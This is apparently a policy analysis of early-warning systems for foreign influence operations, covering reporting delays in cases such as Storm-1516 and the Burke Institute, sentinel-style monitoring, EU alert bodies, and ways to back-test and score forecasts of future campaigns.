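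Campaign operators decide how long the gap is, but investigators can shorten both the delay in finding a campaign and the delay in sharing what they found. The sharing delay is easier to shorten because that doesn't require new ways of finding campaigns.

### Delays in real cases

Published reports rarely separate the two delays, so most rows below give their sum, counted from the earliest dated trace to the public report. Four of the cases come from sources other than AI companies. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) exposed a Russia-linked operation that paid people to run fake accounts, four days before Moldova's parliamentary election. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified at least 200 new fake news sites, of which 141 posed as French outlets, according to Euronews. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed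 by Chinese state media* describes sites that reworked material from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, sometimes matching its publishing schedule to the minute. Marinier and Châtelet's *Noise Without Effect* (CheckFirst, 2026) traced Storm-1516's sites about Armenia.

| Operation | Earliest dated trace | Public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Domain registered, February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | 18 months |
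| LKM Company | Domains registered, mid-2025 | September 2026 | About 14 months |
| Paid accounts in Moldova | Active by 2024 | 24 September 2025 | At least 8 months |
| CopyCop's new sites | First domains registered, January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| CGTN's sites | Most set up January–March 2025 | August 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| Storm-1516's sites about Armenia | Identified November–December 2025 | 10 June 2026 | 5 to 7 months |
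| Malaysia Pulse | Domain registered, 10 May 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 months |

The median delay is about eight months, but several of these figures depend on the start date used. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked archived copies of the Burke Institute's site and found nothing published there before October 2025. Counting from then cuts the delay in that case from 18 months to ten or eleven. OpenAI sampled articles from the site dated as early as September 2025, so the operators may have backdated some, or the archive may have missed them.

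The LKM case has a different ambiguity, which is when Anthropic detected the network. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination "on September 11, 2025", when the sites published near-identical articles within minutes of each other. If the company noticed that day, it found the network within about three months and took a year to tell the public, so the remedy is faster publication. If it found those articles later while looking back, most of the 14 months passed before detection, so the remedy is better detection. Anthropic's report does not settle which is right.

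For Storm-1516, the table shows only the sharing delay. CheckFirst says it identified at least 72 of the network's sites in November and December 2025, and it published the list three days after Armenia voted.

The real delays are probably longer than those in the table, which can't include operations nobody has found. Some partners do hear before the public, though. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other companies and, where it thought appropriate, with authorities, but didn't say when. A newsroom in Yerevan or Nairobi usually has to wait for the public report.

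The best-dated gap comes from the annual threat report of the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), which charts how much two Russian networks published about Moldova and Armenia in each month of 2025. One of them, Matryoshka, targeted Moldova from April but did little about Armenia until July. Subtracting the shortest total delay in the table, four months, from this three-month gap would have given Armenia a lead time of −1 month. The median delay would have given −5 months.

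Other campaigns left even less time for a warning. LKM registered all its domains within ten weeks, so the gap between its first and last countries was probably no more than about 70 days. If it registered the first domain on 1 July 2025, even an instant warning on 11 September, 72 days later, would have come too late for every country on the list. The Burke Institute criticised France, Germany and the United States from one website, so there was no gap. BBS, the firm behind Malaysia Pulse, has no known second target, so its gap can't be measured yet.

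A warning before an election can also help a country that is already under attack. When the EEAS report appeared in March 2026, Storm-1516 had been targeting Armenia for eleven months, but the election was still three months away. By then the EEAS had set up monitoring for Armenia, drawing on its experience in Moldova.

### How disease surveillance uses sentinels

Health agencies face a similar problem and partly solve it by watching a few places closely. In sentinel surveillance for influenza, selected clinics report what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms and send swabs from some of those patients to a laboratory. Agencies choose clinics that see enough patients, can reach a laboratory, will report every week, and together cover different regions and age groups. For early warning, they also choose places that an infection is likely to reach first. Some American mosquito-control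 districts keep chickens outdoors and test their blood for West Nile virus, since the birds may pick it up before people fall ill.

Agencies then check whether the system worked. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's criteria include sensitivity (the share of real outbreaks the system catches), predictive value (the share of alarms that are real), timeliness, and how well the chosen sites represent the wider population. Monitors of influence operations could use the same four measures.

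Flu seasons also resemble the election calendar. Australia's flu season reliably comes months before Europe's because its winter does, so European officials watch it for clues. Their forecasts are still rough because a different strain may dominate by the time winter reaches Europe.

The analogy with flu surveillance fails mainly because operators make choices. Operators who learn that investigators are watching Moldova can start somewhere else, whereas a virus doesn't avoid a clinic that tests for it. A virus also has to pass through infected people, while LKM opened sites for several continents in ten weeks. A laboratory can confirm flu from a single swab, but nobody has an equivalent test for an influence operation. Nobody has a reliable count of ordinary political posts to compare with the suspicious ones either, as a clinic can compare its flu patients with all its patients.

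Sentinels for influence operations would therefore have to rotate. Sensible choices include countries about to vote, languages that several countries share, and news outlets that publish unsolicited articles. A monitoring team would also need a few places picked at random, to show how much activity occurs where nobody expects it. Analysts need that information to correct for detection bias. They also need to know what each place looks like in quiet periods. In its account of its 2025 work, EEAS (2026) describes baseline studies of Nigeria and Kenya and monitoring in sixteen African countries and regions.

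### Watching countries or watching operators

Sentinel monitoring works only if campaigns move in a predictable order, and the two Russian networks in the EEAS data moved in opposite directions. Matryoshka targeted Moldova before Armenia. Storm-1516 concentrated on Armenia from April 2025, shifted towards Moldova before its September election, and then returned to Armenia. Moldova would therefore have been a useful sentinel for Armenia with Matryoshka but not with Storm-1516. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the EEAS report's foreword that the Moldovan playbook was being redeployed in Armenia, which fits Matryoshka much better than Storm-1516.

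The alternative is to follow operators, vendors and tools wherever they work. Marinier and Châtelet found 56 Storm-1516 domains aimed at Armenia and 17 that had targeted France's municipal elections, all on the same online infrastructure. An investigator who started with either group could have found the other by searching for the shared infrastructure, without having to predict the other target. Following a vendor such as BBS means tracking its tenders, sales pitches and software. Anthropic published BBS's domains, server addresses and code repositories so other investigators can look for the same tools in other countries.

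This approach misses operators who are not yet known. A watch list of known Russian networks would have missed the Burke Institute campaign, which OpenAI believed was new and previously unreported, as well as the lone operator in Bangladesh and the Kenyan marketer.

Suppose operators run 100 campaigns a year, each starting in one of 20 countries and later reaching another. A team can either watch four countries or follow a group of known operators who run 40 of the campaigns. If campaigns start equally often in all 20 countries, watching four would catch the start of only 20 campaigns, while following the operators would cover up to 40. Watching countries would beat that only if more than 40 campaigns started in the four chosen, and the known cases show no such concentration.

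The evidence so far favours spending most of the money on tracking operators, with a smaller rotating set of sentinel countries to catch new ones. Investigators have wanted something like this for years. Participants in discussions that Goodwin and Jackson held in 2021 complained that too many investigations stop at one country or one platform. Goodwin and Jackson suggested that more exchange between regions could give early warning of new tactics.

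### Alert systems in Europe

The EU created its Rapid Alert System under a 2018 action plan so that governments could warn one another about disinformation. The system had issued no alerts by the time of a 2021 audit, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points to shortcomings in the European action plan*. The European Court of Auditors found that the system had helped governments share information, but that they were not making full use of it for joint responses. The EEAS account of 2025 lists workshops and training for the system's analysts but gives no number of alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether it has issued any since the audit.

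The EEAS has added a Situational Awareness Hub, an internal unit meant to turn analysis into early warnings and coordinated responses. The EEAS also supports FIMI-ISAC, a network where civil society groups share findings about foreign manipulation. The G7's Rapid Response Mechanism monitored Moldova's 2025 election. The mechanism's three joint statements that year, on a Russian campaign, Hong Kong arrest warrants and Iranian repression abroad, concerned activity already under way.

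In February 2026 the EU opened the European Centre for Democratic Resilience. According to the European Commission, its aims include well-coordinated early warnings. Candidate countries may take part, including Moldova but not Armenia, which was not yet a candidate. EPD's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience Stakeholder Platform* (2026) describes the Centre as primarily a place for member states to exchange information and run joint projects.

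Joining the new EU body is voluntary, and critics doubt that this will be enough. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The European Democracy Shield* compares the body with the Rapid Alert System, which has a poor reputation, and points out that the European Parliament had wanted an independent agency. The Brussels Times' *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'* reports the Swedish MEP Tomas Tobé's fear that some governments would not cooperate properly. That would matter most for early warning if the operators first reached a country whose government had stayed out.

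### Shared formats, tips and election networks

Campaigns are easier to compare across countries if everyone records them in the same way. The EEAS encoded all 540 incidents it detected in 2025 in STIX, a data format that cybersecurity teams use to exchange information about threats. It also agreed with the French agency VIGINUM to group activity into "information manipulation sets". A set is the digital footprint of one persistent actor, who may be unidentified, so analysts can follow that actor from country to country without first proving who pays for the activity. In January, EU DisinfoLab (2026) published templates that guide groups without specialist staff step by step through recording a suspected incident.

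The data have gaps that a format can't fix. The EEAS says it does not cover all regions or languages and that its incidents are a selective sample. Ukraine, France, Moldova and Germany top its list of targets, which partly reflects its focus as a European service.

AI companies warn one another through private tips, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan operator, and through published indicators, such as the identifier that LKM's sites shared. These exchanges address the sharing delay, but they depend on goodwill. Neither company reports how long a tip took to arrive. Kenyan officials, journalists and election monitors are not regularly included.

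Networks also form around particular elections. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) shares evidence through a Rapid Response System, which lets fact-checkers and civil society groups flag material to platforms. It compared the spring 2026 campaigns in Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta, and later found the same patterns in disinformation before German state elections. Such comparisons can help fact-checkers anticipate false stories. They are less useful for finding operators, since a claim such as "the count is rigged" can spread in several countries without anyone organising it.

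Claims of fraud spread around Spain's general election on 29 November 2026 even though people knew what to look for. A quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked concerned electoral fraud, according to EU DisinfoLab. Of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the vote, one in five alleged fraud, and the number rose sharply in the last week. Better warning would not have changed the fact that the national regulator responsible for the Digital Services Act lacked the powers to press platforms to act.

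In 2025, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha, Maria Ressa and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal for dealing with swarms, which are large numbers of AI-run accounts that coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. They called for a UN-backed "AI Influence Observatory" to oversee the problem, continuous detection by platforms, and simulated attacks before elections. An observatory could collect evidence across countries, which no company does now. But it would need data that platforms are reluctant to give even to researchers with a legal right to it, and it would have to report on some UN members while answering to the UN.

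### False alarms and unwanted publicity

Officials will stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. But a warning can be right even if no campaign follows, because a platform may remove the network before it launches in the country concerned. Evaluators should therefore count a warning as correct if investigators later find websites or accounts built for that country, even if the operators never used them.

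Deciding whether to publicize an operation is harder. Most AI-assisted operations reach few people, and a public report can bring them more attention than they got on their own. Operators also learn from it what to fix. After OpenAI showed that the Burke Institute had credited a food scientist with an article on migration, Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the site had changed the name to one of the real authors. The site stayed online, and the institute publicly defended itself as a legitimate think tank.

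These drawbacks are a reason to warn in two steps. Investigators could privately send technical details to platforms, AI companies and local investigators as soon as they have them, then publish once an operation has reached real audiences or a vote is near. CheckFirst's list of 72 sites would have been more useful to Armenian newsrooms in January than in June.

Szczepanski (2026), in *Disinformation*, objects more broadly that the best studies find limited effects on opinion and polarisation, and asks whether the EU's growing budget for the problem is proportionate. The low reach of most known AI operations supports her. Her objection is a reason to keep the system small, build on existing investigators, and measure whether warnings change anything before spending more.

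### Political misuse and privacy

A government could use a warning system against its opponents, or a foreign body could appear to use one against a government. The European Conservative's *Brussels' Rapid Response System* argues that Brussels used the fear of foreign interference to intervene in the campaign in Hungary. The outlet is partisan and relies on unspecified press reports for its claim that platforms had already restricted content about the government. EDMO says its monitoring helps the public understand threats without restricting lawful speech, but it isn't an independent source either, because it runs the monitoring.

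Publishing a log of every flag, including who sent it and what the platform did, would let outsiders check both claims. Separating the people who issue warnings from those who can order removals would also help. Media Freedom Rapid Response's *A true whole-of-society approach, strengthened coordination and human rights and media freedom* (2026) asks for similar protections at the EU's new centre, including for freedom of expression.

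The privacy risk grows with the amount of personal data that investigators collect. Monitoring operators can rely largely on domain names, server addresses and company payment records. Sorting ordinary people's accounts by politics is riskier. The surveillance vendor that Anthropic banned in June 2026 used Claude to label Iranians and Gulf residents as supporters or opponents of the Iranian government, and a monitor that classified users in the same way could be used for the same purpose. AI companies also hold private conversations, so they should share only the identifiers needed to find an operation elsewhere, with a date for deleting them.

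### Testing the designs on past campaigns

Analysts can test the two designs on past campaigns. They would collect every operation with dated traces in at least two countries and order the countries by the dates of those traces, not by when investigators published their reports. They would use half the campaigns to write prediction rules and keep the other half for the test. At each step they could use only what investigators had published by then, so the result would reflect real reporting delays.

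A test would compare three rules for predicting where operations will appear next. The sentinel rule predicts that a campaign seen in a chosen country will reach a named second country within six months. The operator rule predicts the next target from an operator's new domains, servers and clients. The calendar rule predicts that operators will turn to the next important election. The calendar rule is free and already explains much of the order in which Russian networks chose their targets, so a monitoring system is worth paying for only if it predicts better.

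Analysts should fix the thresholds before they see any results. These are reasonable starting points:

| What to measure | Threshold for success |
|---|---|
| Order, for the sentinel rule only | The sentinel country came first in at least 15 of 20 campaigns |
| Lead time | At least 30 days for half of the campaigns that reached a second country |
| False alarms | A campaign, or sites and accounts built for one, followed at least half the warnings |
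| Accuracy of forecasts | An average error at least 10% below the calendar rule's |

The threshold is 15 out of 20 because, if the order were a coin toss, the sentinel would come first at least that often only about 2% of the time.

### Scoring forecasts of future campaigns

Even a carefully designed back-test is flawed, because the people writing the rules already know where the campaigns went. They should also publish forecasts that give the probability of a future campaign in each country. A standard way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if a campaign came and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if a campaign comes and 0.8² = 0.64 if none does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

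In March 2026 the EEAS published something close to a forecast. It listed eight EU countries whose coming elections "may face similar interference patterns": Slovenia, Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Sweden, Latvia and Denmark. It also expected Armenia to remain a key target. Russian networks did target Hungary and Armenia, but Armenia had been under attack for almost a year, so the EEAS had predicted only that the attacks there would continue. Saying that the other countries "may" face interference would not be wrong even if they saw none. The list also left out France's municipal elections, which Storm-1516 targeted. It was not meant to be complete, but a forecast can be scored only if it rules some places out.

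Scoring forecasts also requires investigators to search equally hard everywhere. If they search only the countries on the forecast list, they will miss campaigns elsewhere, and the forecast will seem to come true. A separate team that hasn't seen the forecasts should check every country in the test, including those where forecasters expect nothing, with the same tools and for the same number of hours.

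So far, too few campaigns have been dated to run the back-test. Matryoshka and Storm-1516 in Moldova and Armenia are two usable cases, and few others have reliable first traces in two countries. AI companies and platforms could change this by giving three dates for each case: the earliest trace, the day they noticed it and the day they first told anyone else.

Live forecasts could start with the 2027 elections. EU DisinfoLab expects many votes in Europe that year, with those in France and Poland among the most important. Kenya also votes in 2027. Including it would test the system in a country where platforms and outside funders invest far less, provided that someone pays Kenyan investigators to search as thoroughly as French ones.
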